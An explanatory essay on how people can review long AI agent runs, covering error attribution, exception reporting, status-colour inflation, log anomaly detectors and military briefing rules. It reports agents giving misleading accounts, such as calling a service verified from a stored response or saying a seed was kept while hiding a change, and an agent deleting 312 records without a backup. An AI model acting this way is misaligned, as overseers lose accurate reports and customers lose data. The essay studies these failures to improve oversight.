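An assumption may do no damage until much later in the run. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed agent runs in which human annotators marked the earliest step that introduced the decisive error. The runs continued for a median of 48 steps after that point, and 28.4% of them continued for more than 100. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly lodging prices as totals for two nights. A later check corrected a mistake in the budget for food and activities but left the lodging cost unchanged.

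Reading a price puts nothing at risk by itself, so the possible loss from an error there has to include everything that later steps based on the price, which here is the whole travel budget. A program could estimate that loss by following links from each result to the steps that used it, if the log records those links.

Finding such steps afterwards is hard too. The best of the six methods that Zhang and colleagues compared identified the exact step in 24.1% of runs. Two annotators marking the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, so part of the difficulty is that the origin of an error is often debatable. Wang and colleagues found that the step people consider decisive often comes after the one where the agent first wrote the wrong belief into a plan or list of facts. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), some participants overlooked the original mistake because the agent's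 continued work led them to expect it would correct itself.

### Steps that are dangerous only in context

The same command can be safe at one point in a run and disastrous at another, but a fixed list of dangerous commands would treat both cases alike. Deleting 312 records is a nuisance if there is a backup and may be irreversible if there isn't, so the failed search for a backup at step 630 makes the deletion at step 641 much more serious.

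It would also ignore steps that are normally harmless. In another of the Codex tests, the agent was comparing two search methods on 24 problems when a permission error stopped it from running them in parallel. It switched to running them one after another, an ordinary precaution. But the new code used a single source of random numbers for all the problems, whereas the saved results for the other method had used a fresh source for each. The agent without the graph reported that it had kept the same seed, the number that starts a random sequence, which was true but hid the difference. The agent with the graph noticed the difference, restored the separate sequences and ran the comparison again. The new method won both times, so the error would have affected how much the result could be trusted, but not which method won.

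A program should therefore estimate losses after the run, when it can take into account what else happened.

### Steps that never happened

A ranking of the log can't include a check that the agent never made. In a third Codex test, the agent had to verify that its software could reach an outside service. All four checks passed, and without the graph the agent reported the service as verified. But the checks had used a stored response, and the agent had not contacted the service.

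If the company has a checklist of expected steps, such as "make a backup before deleting", a program can score each step missing from the log. Entries such as "verify the result" are too general, because different runs need different checks. Wang and colleagues classed 44 of their failed runs as cases of incorrect verification. In some, the agent should have checked the source of a claimed fact. In others, it should have checked the actual state of the system, or whether it was working on the task the user had set.

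### Random samples as a check on the ranking

Nobody reads the steps ranked lowest. The company can find out what it is missing by having someone read a few of them at random.

A random sample is a poor way to find one particular error. A sample of 60 of the 1,200 steps has a 5% chance of including a given bad step. At 750 words a step, those 60 steps would take more than three hours to read. For a 90% chance, the reader would need to read 1,080 steps.

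Random sampling works much better when errors are common. If ten steps were bad, the same sample would include at least one of them about 40% of the time, and with 45 bad steps the chance would be about 90%. Sampling records within a highlighted step can work even better. If a tenth of the deleted customers were not duplicates, 20 records drawn at random would include at least one of them 88% of the time. In the invented run, all 312 deletions were mistakes, so checking a single record would be enough if the reader could tell that it was not a duplicate.

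Sampling low-ranked steps over many runs can also show how well the ranking works. If a night's run has 1,200 low-ranked steps and a sample of 60 contains no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 5%, or 60 bad steps that night. After 1,800 sampled steps from different nights with no errors, the plausible maximum falls to about two a night. This helps in deciding whether to keep the ranking, but it comes too late to help customers affected by errors in the first runs. Sampling also can't reveal a step that the agent should have taken but didn't.

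### What a highlight does to everything else

Highlighting some steps changes how people treat the rest. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) had 163 people look for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background designed to resemble a mammogram. A third of the images contained a T. Some participants saw no cues, while others saw a red circle around one of the letters. When there was a T, the circle marked it either 75% or 25% of the time.

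| | No circles | Circle right 75% of the time | Circle right 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Ts found | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| Ts found when circled | – | 89% | 84% |
| Ts found when the circle was elsewhere | – | 42% | 62% |

The reliable circles helped overall, but people who had them were much worse at finding the Ts that the circles missed. The unreliable circles did not have this drawback, but they gave no clear benefit. Participants had not been told how accurate the circles were, so they seem to have learned from experience how much to rely on them.

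By these figures, people who rely on highlights as heavily as the 75% group did would find more targets than people working unaided only if the highlights covered more than about 45% of the targets. At 45% coverage, they would find 0.45 × 89% + 0.55 × 42%, or roughly the 63% that people found unaided. The monitors on FeedbackTrace fully identified between 34% and 45% of decisions. Looking for a T is too different from reading a log for this comparison to be strong evidence, but it suggests that a monitor of that quality could leave a reviewer who trusts it no better off than one working unaided.

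Programmers behave similarly. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) asked 29 developers to review programs that contained planted problems. Developers who started from a review written by ChatGPT (using GPT-4) kept 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the places it pointed to. They reported more minor problems than developers working alone, but not more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. A current model would find more problems, but that wouldn't necessarily make people search the rest of the code, since developers given a review that covered every planted problem also stayed close to the places it mentioned. One likely reason, given by a developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), is that reviewers may assume the bot would have mentioned any other issue.

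Marking can also help people search more thoroughly. *Errors in visual search* reports that circling every item, instead of only the suspicious ones, reduced errors, mainly because people looked at places they would otherwise have skipped. For the overnight run, the equivalent is a list of every command that changed customer data, in the order the agent ran them, with none emphasised. A reviewer can go through a dozen commands, but if there are 300, the company has to group or rank them, and should state next to the highlighted ones how many others nobody has checked.

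## Reporting only exceptions and totals

A ranked list of steps still gives the reviewer something to read after every run. A company can go further and use management by exception, where it asks for individual reports only on exceptions, which are events that depart from a set standard. It gets everything else as roll-ups, which are totals, averages or status colours that each summarise many events.

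### Taylor's exception principle

The engineer Frederick Taylor described an "exception principle" in *Shop Management* (1911), first published in 1903. He had seen managers swamped by letters and reports, initialling each one in the belief that this kept them in close touch with the business. He wanted them to receive short reports that covered every part of the business and always included comparisons. An assistant would go over even these summaries first and point out especially good or bad departures from past averages or set standards. The manager could then see in a few minutes how things were going, and would have time to consider policy and study the character of the important people under him.

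Taylor's manager therefore still got a summary of everything, with the exceptions marked. The stricter version leaves out events within the standard, so the reader has nothing to compare the exceptions with. It also tends to leave out unusually good results, which would be a mistake with agents. An agent that reviews 240 proofs in a tenth of the usual time may have found a faster method or opened only one of the proofs.

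Reporting only exceptions and totals depends on the assistant, who reads what the manager doesn't. For an agent's run, the assistant is usually a program or a second model.

### Letting the machine act unless somebody objects

Automation researchers also use "management by exception" for a machine that goes ahead unless a person stops it. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, reproduces Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale from 1978. At level 5, the computer acts only if a person approves (management by consent). At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the action (management by exception). At level 9, the computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.

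In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) tested level 6 in a simulation. Twelve people each supervised four military drones. For three participants, the computer armed and fired the weapons after giving them up to 30 seconds to object. The other nine fired the weapons themselves, with varying amounts of help in scheduling. Occasionally a message removed a target from the list, and the participant had to make sure no drone attacked it.

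The level-6 group did best on several measures, including how long the drones waited for attention. Across all groups, participants destroyed eight targets they should have spared, seven of them in the busier of two sessions. The level-6 group made more of these errors than the two groups with intermediate help. Cummings and Mitchell take this as a sign of complacency and advise against management by exception where a mistaken action would have serious consequences.

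This experiment only weakly supports the advice, which may still be right. The differences in wrongful strikes were not statistically significant (p = 0.878), and complacency about automation can't explain why the group with the least help also made more errors than the two in between. Of two earlier studies by Ruff and colleagues, the first supported management by consent and the second found no difference. The danger is real, though. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan mention the US Army's Patriot missile system, which often ran in a mode like level 6 and shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war, killing three people.

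The morning reviewer has less control than any of these operators. The agent has already acted, and a program has selected which of its actions to report, so this is closer to level 9 than to level 6.

### What silence means

Management by exception relies on the rarely stated premise that all is well when no exceptions are reported. This premise is false if the standard is wrong, the detector is broken, or the failure looks normal.

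If the company's monitoring program reports only deletions of more than 1,000 records, it will miss step 641, which deleted 312. A threshold based on past averages would also miss it if the agent had been deleting real customers every month, because the averages would include those mistaken deletions.

The British Ministry of Defence had this problem during trials of the Ajax armoured vehicle, when crews complained of tingling feet and other effects of noise and vibration. The barrister Clive Sheldon, who investigated at the government's request, found in *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (2023) that some of the project team dismissed the complaints as anecdotal and put too much weight on formal reports of injury. One officer told him that the Army saw such symptoms as "normal business". In August 2020, an internal report described apparent injuries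 in striking terms, but officials did not think it warranted alerting senior leaders. Ministers first heard of the problem that November.

Sheldon recommended that staff pass on safety concerns as soon as they have "seeds of doubt", which in effect lowers the threshold for an exception. The drawback is that more concerns get reported, and he also found that the senior leaders missed the importance of noise and vibration mainly because they were dealing with so many other technical and safety issues at the time.

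A broken detector contributed to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company:

- At 14:14, the program that raised alarms stalled.
- At 14:41, its server failed. The backup server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later.
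- Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major power lines sagged into overgrown trees and went out of service.
- At 15:08, IT staff finished restarting the main server. The start-up checks showed every process running, but the alarm program was still frozen.
- At 15:42, a control room operator told the IT staff that the alarms weren't working.

For almost an hour and a half, the operators took the lack of alarms to mean the system was safe. Paper kept scrolling through the chart printers, but the pens drew flat lines because no new data was arriving. The investigators found no sign that anybody noticed. When a neighbouring utility phoned about a line fault at 14:27, an operator dismissed the information, which didn't match what his own tools showed. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a technical report by the North American Electric Reliability Council, FirstEnergy had no regular diagnostic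 test that reported the state of the alarm program.

If the program monitoring the overnight agent froze at step 600, the morning report would list no exceptions after that step, just as if there had been none.

Even a working detector with a sensible standard can miss the deletion at step 641, because it finished without an error and its duration and cost were normal. Software that learns from past logs what is normal can catch anomalies that nobody wrote a rule for, but a wrong deletion among hundreds of correct ones may look normal too.

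### A 99% success rate

Totals can hide a failure that the monitoring program recorded. If 12 of the 1,200 overnight steps ended in an error, and 9 of those were among the 15 steps that touched billing, an overall error rate of 1% would hide a 60% error rate in the billing steps.

| | Steps | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Everything else | 1,185 | 1,182 | 99.7% |
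| Whole run | 1,200 | 1,188 | 99% |

A reviewer who sees only the last row will think the night went well. Billing makes up only 15 of the 1,200 steps (1.25%), so the overall success rate would have been 99.75% if every billing step had succeeded and still 98.5% if every one had failed.

Harmless steps also raise the success rate. If the agent had first read another 1,200 files without trouble, the same 12 errors would have given it a rate of 99.5%.

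"Succeeded" here means only that a step finished without an error, so the deletion of 312 real customers counts as one of the 1,188 successes. The nine billing errors could also overstate the damage, because agents often retry failed steps and this one could have made the same changes correctly later. Counting the billing accounts that were correct at the end of the night would be more useful.

Averaging across runs hides even more. Suppose that the agent takes 15 billing steps every night for 30 nights, and that all of them succeed on the other 29. The average success rate for billing that month is

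(29 × 100% + 40%) ÷ 30 = 98%

A company that had sensibly separated billing from everything else would still conclude that billing was fine.

### Colours that improve on the way up

A status colour leaves out even more detail about a project than a percentage does. In its guidance on review ratings, the UK's Infrastructure and Projects Authority tells teams reviewing government projects to give a single rating of red, amber or green, and does not accept separate ratings for different parts of a project. The Authority also acknowledges there that some teams had chosen a rating because they worried about how a red would affect the project, or had given too much weight to the preference of the official in charge.

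Status colours can also change as managers pass them up. InfoQ's *Project Status Green Shift* describes a project whose status is red when a developer reports it, yellow when the developer's manager does, and fine one level higher. Webster (2008), in *The Wetware Crisis*, gives an example from a large corporation preparing its computers for the year 2000. The heads of about 20 divisions and departments reported a colour every week. Four weeks before the deadline, nearly all reported green. A week later, almost all reported yellow or red. The coordinator asked what they had learned since the week before, and nobody had much of an answer.

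Webster believes that one layer of management usually separates the people who know a project is in trouble from those above them who think it is going well. The software writer Gerald Weinberg replied under the article that, in his experience, every layer adds "a little fudge".

*The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2014) describes a study in which 56 experienced software project managers wrote biased reports 60% of the time. The bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so at least 40% of their reports were too optimistic. If a red status had to pass through three such managers, and every optimistic report improved the colour, it would reach the top unchanged at most 22% of the time (0.6³). This assumes that the managers act independently, which the sudden change in Webster's example makes doubtful.

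According to the Ajax inquiry, the programme director told the official in charge in 2019 that there was a 10% chance of having the first vehicles ready for operations by July 2020. That October, the official's quarterly report to the ministry's central staff rated the programme amber and said the date was "challenging but remains achievable". Sheldon accepts that a date with a 10% chance is achievable in the strict sense, but says a reasonable reader would have expected a fair chance.

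The official in charge had also heard a more hopeful view from the director responsible for equipment, and the form was designed for one person's judgment. In several reports, the bad news was in tables underneath an upbeat narrative, and staff reused the narrative, not the tables, in briefings for ministers. Sheldon found no misconduct. He recommended giving dissenting team members their own space in these reports and having the official in charge confirm that he or she had looked for dissenting views.

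Ministers had a similar problem two years later. Senior staff told the defence minister that the Ajax vehicle was "demonstrably safe", according to UK Defence Journal. In November 2025 the ministry declared it ready for its first operational use, and later that month 35 soldiers reported symptoms during an exercise. A review found that the briefings were accurate in calling the vehicle safe to operate, but left out the full accumulated risk that people at lower levels knew about (Markson, 2026, *'Angry is an understatement'*). The ministry withdrew its declaration and removed the official in charge.

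A chain of agents can produce a similar result, even though agents have no careers to protect. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, main agents with incomplete reviews were less likely to admit the gap when subagents had done the reading. This is easier to fix with agents than with managers, because a program can calculate the overall status directly from every log instead of collecting it through the layers in between. Organisations often have no second source like this. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, Canada's Auditor General told a parliamentary committee that nobody above the people running one government project could tell whether their reports were true.

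Checking people more closely can also backfire. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (2014) describes projects in which teams that thought their auditors were unfair began to report defensively. The auditors took this for deception or incompetence and checked more closely, which made the distrust worse.

### Hundreds of runs a day

The best argument for reporting only exceptions is that a company with enough agents has no other practical way to decide what people read. In August 2026, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body for cloud software, published a post by a team whose agents run hundreds of sessions a day. A program analyses every finished session and flags those with loops, high costs or tool errors, and people review only the flagged ones.

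Reviewing 300 sessions a day at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours, which is full-time work for more than 12 people. A smaller team would realistically give all 300 a quick approval instead. If the program flags 5% of the sessions, one person can read those 15 properly in five hours.

Flags of this kind find real faults. The team says a sudden rise in cost almost always indicates a bug, such as an agent calling the same tool repeatedly. Because a fast loop can use up the budget before anyone reads an alert, the team also sets fixed limits on repeated calls to stop the agent before that happens.

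None of this shows that the other 285 sessions went well. The same post warns that agents "produce plausible-looking output that's subtly wrong", and they can do so quickly, cheaply and without tool errors. The program would probably not have flagged the overnight deletion, and the team gives no figures for how many bad sessions the program misses.

### Better totals

The company can keep its exceptions and still give the reviewer some grounds for believing the silence. For the overnight run, a few extra lines might read:

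- Steps finished without an error: 1,188 of 1,200. Worst group: billing, 6 of 15.
- Customer records deleted: 312 (usual night: about 20). Compared with their supposed duplicates: 40.
- Monitoring program: read all 1,200 steps and caught both test errors.

These take less than 20 seconds to read. The first line puts the worst case next to the average. It gives counts as well as a rate because small groups often look bad by chance. For example, a group of two steps with one harmless timeout has a success rate of 50%.

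The report should group actions by the harm an error could do, with separate totals for payments, deletions, outgoing messages and changes to permissions. The company should choose the groups before the run, so that the report's writer can't pick flattering ones. The usual figure in the second line allows the kind of comparison Taylor wanted. It would have made the deletion stand out even though no rule classed it as an exception.

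The number of records checked matters because "no exceptions" could mean that the agent compared all 312 records or none of them. If it compared 40 at random and found nothing wrong, the 312 could still plausibly include about 20 wrong deletions. If it chose the 40 easiest, the result is weak evidence about the rest.

The third line is meant to show that the detector works. A regular signal that the monitoring program is running would not be enough. FirstEnergy's start-up checks showed every process running while the alarms stayed frozen. The CNCF post recommends a single command that tests whether an agent's model, databases and other services respond. This can find a dead connection but doesn't test whether a bad step would produce a flag. To test that, the company could add a fake customer to a copy of the database, delete it during the night and see whether the deletion appears in the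 morning report. It would need other tests for payments and emails.

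## Finding anomalies in the logs of computer systems

IT operations teams practised management by exception on logs long before AI agents existed, because servers write far more than an agent does. *Drain* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) puts the output of a large service at 50 gigabytes an hour, or 120 to 200 million lines. Engineers used to write search patterns by hand for the lines they cared about, but this stopped working as logs grew and developers added hundreds of new logging statements a month. The people maintaining the patterns often didn't know why somebody else's code printed a line. According to Wei Xu's dissertation, *System Problem Detection by Mining Console Logs*, companies rarely used these logs because programs couldn't easily parse them.

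Most automated log readers now follow roughly the same sequence:

1. Turn each line into a template by separating its fixed words from the values that change.
2. Group lines that belong together, such as all those about one file or one hour.
3. Learn what normal groups look like.
4. Flag departures from normal.
5. Summarize the flagged lines for an engineer.

### Turning lines into templates

Suppose that before the company had an agent, a conventional script cleaned the customer database every night and printed lines like these:

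- Comparing record 1041 with record 2207
- Deleted record 2207 from customers
- Comparing record 1388 with record 3052
- Deleted record 3052 from customers

Drain, the parser that He and colleagues built, reads one line at a time:

1. It removes any values that match simple patterns supplied by the user, such as IP addresses. Assume that nobody has supplied a pattern for record numbers.
2. It counts the words. The first line has six, so Drain compares it only with other six-word lines.
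3. It sorts the line by its first word or words, here "Comparing". Words that contain digits share one branch, so "120 bytes received" doesn't create a new branch for every number.
4. It compares the line with each template on that branch. The similarity is the share of positions that hold the same word.
5. If the best similarity reaches a set threshold, the line joins that template, and Drain replaces the words that differ with asterisks. Otherwise the line becomes a new template.

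The first two lines match no existing template, so each becomes a new one. The third line has the same word as the first in four of six positions, a similarity of 0.67. This is above the threshold of 0.4, so the third line joins the first, and their template becomes "Comparing record * with record *". The fourth line matches the second in four of five positions, so their template becomes "Deleted record * from customers".

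Real logs shrink much more than this. One widely used log from HDFS, a system that stores large files in blocks across many computers, has 11.2 million lines but only 29 templates. Drain parsed it in about five and a half minutes. *MicroRCA-Agent* (2025) still uses Drain to shrink logs before language models look for the cause of an incident.

In the overnight run, though, every deletion gets the same template, whether or not the record was a duplicate. A program can keep the record numbers separately, but a detector that looks only at templates doesn't use them.

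### Predicting the next line

In *DeepLog*, Du, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a small neural network on normal logs to predict the next template from the last few. On a normal night, the old script might log start, open, back up, compare, delete, compare, compare, delete, close. If the network predicts from the last two lines, its first training examples are "start, open → back up" and "open, back up → compare".

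On later nights, the network gives every template a probability of coming next. After "delete, compare", it might give 55% to another deletion, 43% to another comparison and 2% to closing the table. DeepLog accepts the *g* most likely templates and flags anything else. With *g* set to 2, it would accept a deletion or a comparison and flag closing the table early.

The method can also reveal a missing step, because the next line appears too early. If the script skipped the backup, a comparison would come right after "open". DeepLog would flag it unless comparisons were also among the *g* most likely templates at that point. A low *g* catches more of these cases but raises more false alarms. On HDFS, the network's top prediction was right for 88.9% of normal lines, so a *g* of 1 would have flagged the other 11%. Du and colleagues set *g* to 9.

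Each template has a separate model that checks the values. If the script printed how many records it deleted each night, this model would probably flag a count of 312 after weeks of counts near 20.

DeepLog also helps the engineer work out what happened. In one example from a cloud system, it predicted "Deleting instance files" after "Instance destroyed successfully", but an error appeared instead. This tells the engineer that the failure happened while the system was cleaning up after removing a virtual machine. Xu's dissertation instead turns the detector's results into a decision tree, for operators who don't know the algorithms.

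Du and colleagues trained DeepLog on 4,855 normal HDFS sessions, each covering one block of data. They tested it on 553,366 normal and 15,200 abnormal sessions. It missed 619 abnormal ones and wrongly flagged 833 normal ones, for an F1 score of 0.96.

DeepLog did much worse on BGL, a log from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer in which new kinds of lines keep appearing. After training on the first 1% of the normal lines, it wrongly flagged 40.1% of the rest. This fell to 1.7% when it could learn from its false alarms, but the researchers assumed that a user would correctly report every one.

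### Why the test scores were too high

By 2022 many detectors had F1 scores above 0.9 on these public logs. In *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, Le and Zhang (2022) retested five of them. They first split BGL into training and test data by time instead of at random. A random split lets a detector train on lines written after the ones it is tested on, which is impossible in real use.

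| Detector | F1, random split | F1, split by time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | 0.927 | 0.426 |
| LogAnomaly | 0.931 | 0.483 |
| PLELog | 0.949 | 0.744 |
| CNN | 0.978 | 0.908 |
| LogRobust | 0.981 | 0.967 |

CNN and LogRobust held up best. Both use the meaning of the words in a template and train on labelled anomalies, which most companies don't have.

They also depend on correct labels. When Le and Zhang mislabelled 1% of the HDFS training data, both F1 scores fell by more than a third. With 10% mislabelled, LogRobust's F1 was 0.161.

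Scores also depend on the share of anomalies in the data. LogRobust's F1 on HDFS was 0.982 when anomalies made up 15% of the data and 0.513 when they made up 0.1%. F1 can also be high despite many false alarms, because it doesn't count the normal data that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. On a log from the Spirit supercomputer, DeepLog had an F1 of 0.929 with a random split but flagged 61% of the normal periods as anomalies.

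Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026) explain why HDFS is so easy in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*. Its 575,061 sessions contain only 589 different combinations of template counts. After a random split, 99.95% of the test sessions had the same counts as some training session, so a detector could do well largely by memorizing the training data. On BGL, their six detectors had F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.99 with a random split and 0.27 to 0.49 with a split by time. Nearly half of BGL's templates first appeared in the test period.

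### Language models as log readers

Language models might cope better with new log lines because they can use the meaning of the words. *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection* (Li, Wang and Lu, 2026) tested small open models on HDFS, BGL and a third log, Thunderbird, using earlier lines for training and later ones for testing. After training on labelled examples, the best models averaged an F1 of about 99 out of 100. With only instructions or a few examples in the prompt, the averages were 58 to 61.

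The score of 99 is hard to compare with Xiao and colleagues' much lower scores because Li, Wang and Lu don't give the share of anomalies in their test data, and because splitting HDFS by time wouldn't remove its near-identical sessions. The field also relies heavily on the same few logs. Nearly all the detectors listed in *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of the field, used HDFS, BGL or Thunderbird.

Larger models need less training. *LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection* (Patel, 2026) reports F1 scores of 81 to 88 for GPT-4 with no examples, and 88 to 94 with five examples and some background on the system. Small trained models scored 93 to 99. These figures are rough, since the paper's introduction claims a much larger benefit from the background information than its tables show. GPT-4 is also old, and current models would presumably do better.

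These tests measure only detection. A model could flag the right hour of a log and still give the engineer a misleading summary of it, for instance because of the biases that affect summaries of any long text.

### Fourteen flags, two of them real

Suppose that two of the overnight run's 1,200 steps were wrong, and that a detector catches 95% of bad steps and wrongly flags 1% of good ones:

- real flags: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9
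- false flags: 1,198 × 0.01 = 12.0
- share of flags that are real: 1.9 ÷ 13.9 = 14%.

The detector raises about 14 flags on the overnight log, of which about 2 are real, and its F1 is 0.24. On a test set in which half the steps were bad, 99% of the same detector's flags would be right and its F1 would be 0.97. This difference is due to the base-rate problem, in which even a small rate of false alarms produces more false flags than real ones because errors are rare.

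Fourteen flags is still a good result for a single night. The reviewer has 14 steps to check instead of 1,200, and at two minutes each they would take 28 minutes, only eight more than the 20 available. Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching more errors. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of good steps, it would raise about three flags, and 61% of them would be real errors. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would catch only 0.1 more errors per night on average.

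The problem is much worse across many runs. If a company has 300 such runs a day and one in ten contains two bad steps, the same detector raises about 3,660 flags a day, of which 57 mark actual bad steps. Checking a day's flags would take about 120 hours.

When people see too many alarms, most of them false, they start to ignore them. Operations and security teams call this alert fatigue. The studies of log detectors count false alarms and don't measure how people react, but the counts alone are discouraging. Even after learning from feedback, DeepLog would raise about 74,000 false alarms on BGL. Le and Zhang divided the log into 3,606 hours, so that is about 20 false alarms an hour, on top of roughly 95 correct flags.

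We know less about how quickly people stop paying attention. In Moher and colleagues' experiment, people still found most of the circled targets when most of the circles were wrong, but they didn't have to keep responding to alarms for months. Flags also raise the share of bad steps among the steps a person reads, here from 0.17% to 14%, which should reduce the tendency to miss rare targets.

One remedy is to rank the steps by how suspicious they are and give the reviewer only as many as they have time to check. Xiao and colleagues evaluated some detectors by how many anomalies appeared in the top 1% or 5% of each detector's ranking.

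### Anomaly detectors on agent runs

*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (late 2025) described established anomaly detection methods as unexplored for AI agents. Researchers have since tried them in several papers.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) found that standard outlier detectors had F1 scores of 0.53 to 0.69 on agents' plans. These detectors averaged all the steps of a plan into one set of numbers, so a single bad step barely changed the result. Advani's model reads the steps in order and compares them with the task. It scored 0.92 on test data in which a language model had inserted wrong steps into nearly half the plans.

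By those figures, the model wrongly flags about 5% of good plans. If one plan in 100 were faulty, only about one in six flagged plans would actually be faulty. The model caught 86% and 92% of the faulty runs in two outside collections, but neither collection contained any good runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Its F1 fell from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of 11 or more, and the overnight run has 1,200 steps.

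A reviewer also needs to know which step is wrong. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made faulty runs by altering one step of a good run and having a model continue from there. Small models without special training identified the faulty step less than 10% of the time. A small model that the researchers trained to find it succeeded 54% of the time, and 38% of the time on a kind of task missing from its training.

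Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied failures that nobody had planted. Their agents served simulated airline and shop customers, and failed without crashing in 596 of 660 runs. The researchers measured each detector by its AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

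| What the detector used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Another language model's verdict | 0.433 |
| How far the text differed from successful runs | 0.551 |
| Unusual patterns of steps | 0.619 |
| Repeated steps | 0.670 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| The agent's internal activity | 0.787 |

Counting steps beat every method except reading the agent's internal activity, the numbers its neural network computes before each action. Companies can read this activity only in models they run themselves. Even reading internal activity scored only 0.624 on failures in which no tool reported an error. The language model that gave verdicts was fairly small and called 99% of the runs failures.

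In 89% of the failures, no single action had made the goal impossible to achieve. The agent had usually stopped or handed the customer to a human, which looks like ordinary behaviour. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review rather than replace it.

### What carries over from servers to agents

Server logs suit anomaly detection because the same program does the same things thousands of times. Agents rarely repeat themselves that closely. The overnight agent might back up the table first on Monday, compare records first on Tuesday, and write a new script on Wednesday. A detector trained on Monday's log would flag much of Wednesday's just because it was new, as DeepLog did with the BGL logs.

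Many of those flagged steps would be harmless. However, the detector would probably accept step 641, because it has the same template as any correct deletion and could come where the detector predicted a deletion. Server faults are often easier to find. For example, the abnormal HDFS sessions include lines such as "write exception".

Agent logs have the advantage of being small enough for a language model to read in full. At Patel's price of $8.40 per 1,000 checks, having GPT-4 check 120 million server lines in blocks of 20 would cost about $50,000 for each hour of log. Checking each of the 1,200 overnight steps separately would cost about $10, although long steps would raise the price. A company can therefore afford to have a model check whether each deletion was right, instead of only whether a deletion was likely at that point.

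If the agent does the same job every night, the company can still compare totals between nights, even when the order of the steps changes. Rules about order are harder to learn from an agent's logs. DeepLog could learn from the old script's logs that a backup comes before the first deletion, but with an agent, somebody has to put that rule on a checklist.

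## Briefing rules from armies and intelligence services

Even after a program has found the entries that matter, somebody has to report them to a reader who wasn't there. Commanders and presidents have long had to make decisions in a few minutes based on work they did not see. Armies and intelligence services have written rules for the reports these leaders get.

### The conclusion first

The US Army's regulation on correspondence, AR 25-50, requires writers to put the main point at the beginning, a practice soldiers call "bottom line up front". A reader who stops after the first sentence has still read the main point.

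The overnight agent's report, "Duplicates cleaned, all checks pass," followed this rule, since it contained only a bottom line. But a writer can put the conclusion first and still choose the wrong one. The agent opened by saying it had finished, when the reviewer needed to know that 312 customer records were gone and that the agent had found no backup.

### Fixed fields in a situation report

A situation report is a military unit's account of its location and condition, written on a form with numbered lines. The first seven lines of the form in Army Study Guide's *Commander's Situation Report [SITREP]* are for the date and time, the unit making the report, any earlier report it refers to, the originating unit, the unit the report is about, and that unit's home and present locations.

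Separate lines for the reporting unit and the unit it reports on would be useful for agents with subagents. A reviewer could see at once whether the main agent had deleted the records itself or was passing on a subagent's account.

U.S. Marine Corps guidance gives two reasons for fixed fields, supporting analysis and making sure the data are complete. An empty line labelled "Backup made before deletion" is easier to notice on a form than a missing mention of a backup in ordinary prose, which looks finished without it. Forms also make it easy to compare one night's report with another's.

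But a form covers only what its designer thought of, and an agent that overclaims in prose can also overclaim on a form. The company should have a program fill in any line whose answer is in the log, such as the number of rows deleted, and leave the agent only the lines that need judgment.

### What the commander must always hear

Before an operation, commanders also list the information they will need for the decisions they expect to face. The US military calls the items on this list the commander's critical information requirements. *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), a paper from Joint Staff J7, the Pentagon's joint training staff, divides them into questions about the enemy and the surroundings and questions about the commander's own forces.

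The staff propose the requirements while planning the operation, and the commander approves them. Planners link each requirement to a decision and note the possible action, its risk and its urgency. Headquarters also have to specify whom to notify, how soon, and what counts as notification (a phone call or an email). The list needs regular review because the mission changes.

For the overnight run, the reviewer could have written one requirement the evening before:

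- **Decision:** whether to let the agent go ahead with a large deletion.
- **Information:** the agent is about to delete more than 50 customer records, or can't find a backup.
- **Notification:** phone the person on call and wait for an answer.

The call would have come after step 630, when the search for a backup had failed and the customer records were still in the database. This rule could therefore have prevented the damage, whereas most reporting rules can only improve the morning message. If a program had enforced the rule, it would have worked even if the agent considered the deletion routine.

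Joint Staff J7 distinguishes critical requirements from "wake-up criteria", which are events a commander wants to hear about quickly even if there is nothing to decide. Examples include a soldier's death or a command post losing communications for more than two hours. Mixing the two draws senior commanders into minor matters. Keeping a requirement for a decision the commander has already delegated does the same, and it also slows down the subordinates who have to report. Likewise, a reviewer who has let the agent choose file names shouldn't ask it to report on them.

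Lists of requirements tend to grow. A column on the website Armchair General describes the questions about the enemy as the most abused part of the system and says they are commonly a huge list covering every aspect of the enemy's plan. It quotes General Frederick Franks, who tried to limit himself to six. *Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps* (Cline, Evans and Harrington, 2025) calls managing these questions a persistent challenge for an army whose intelligence staffs have more sensor data than they can handle.

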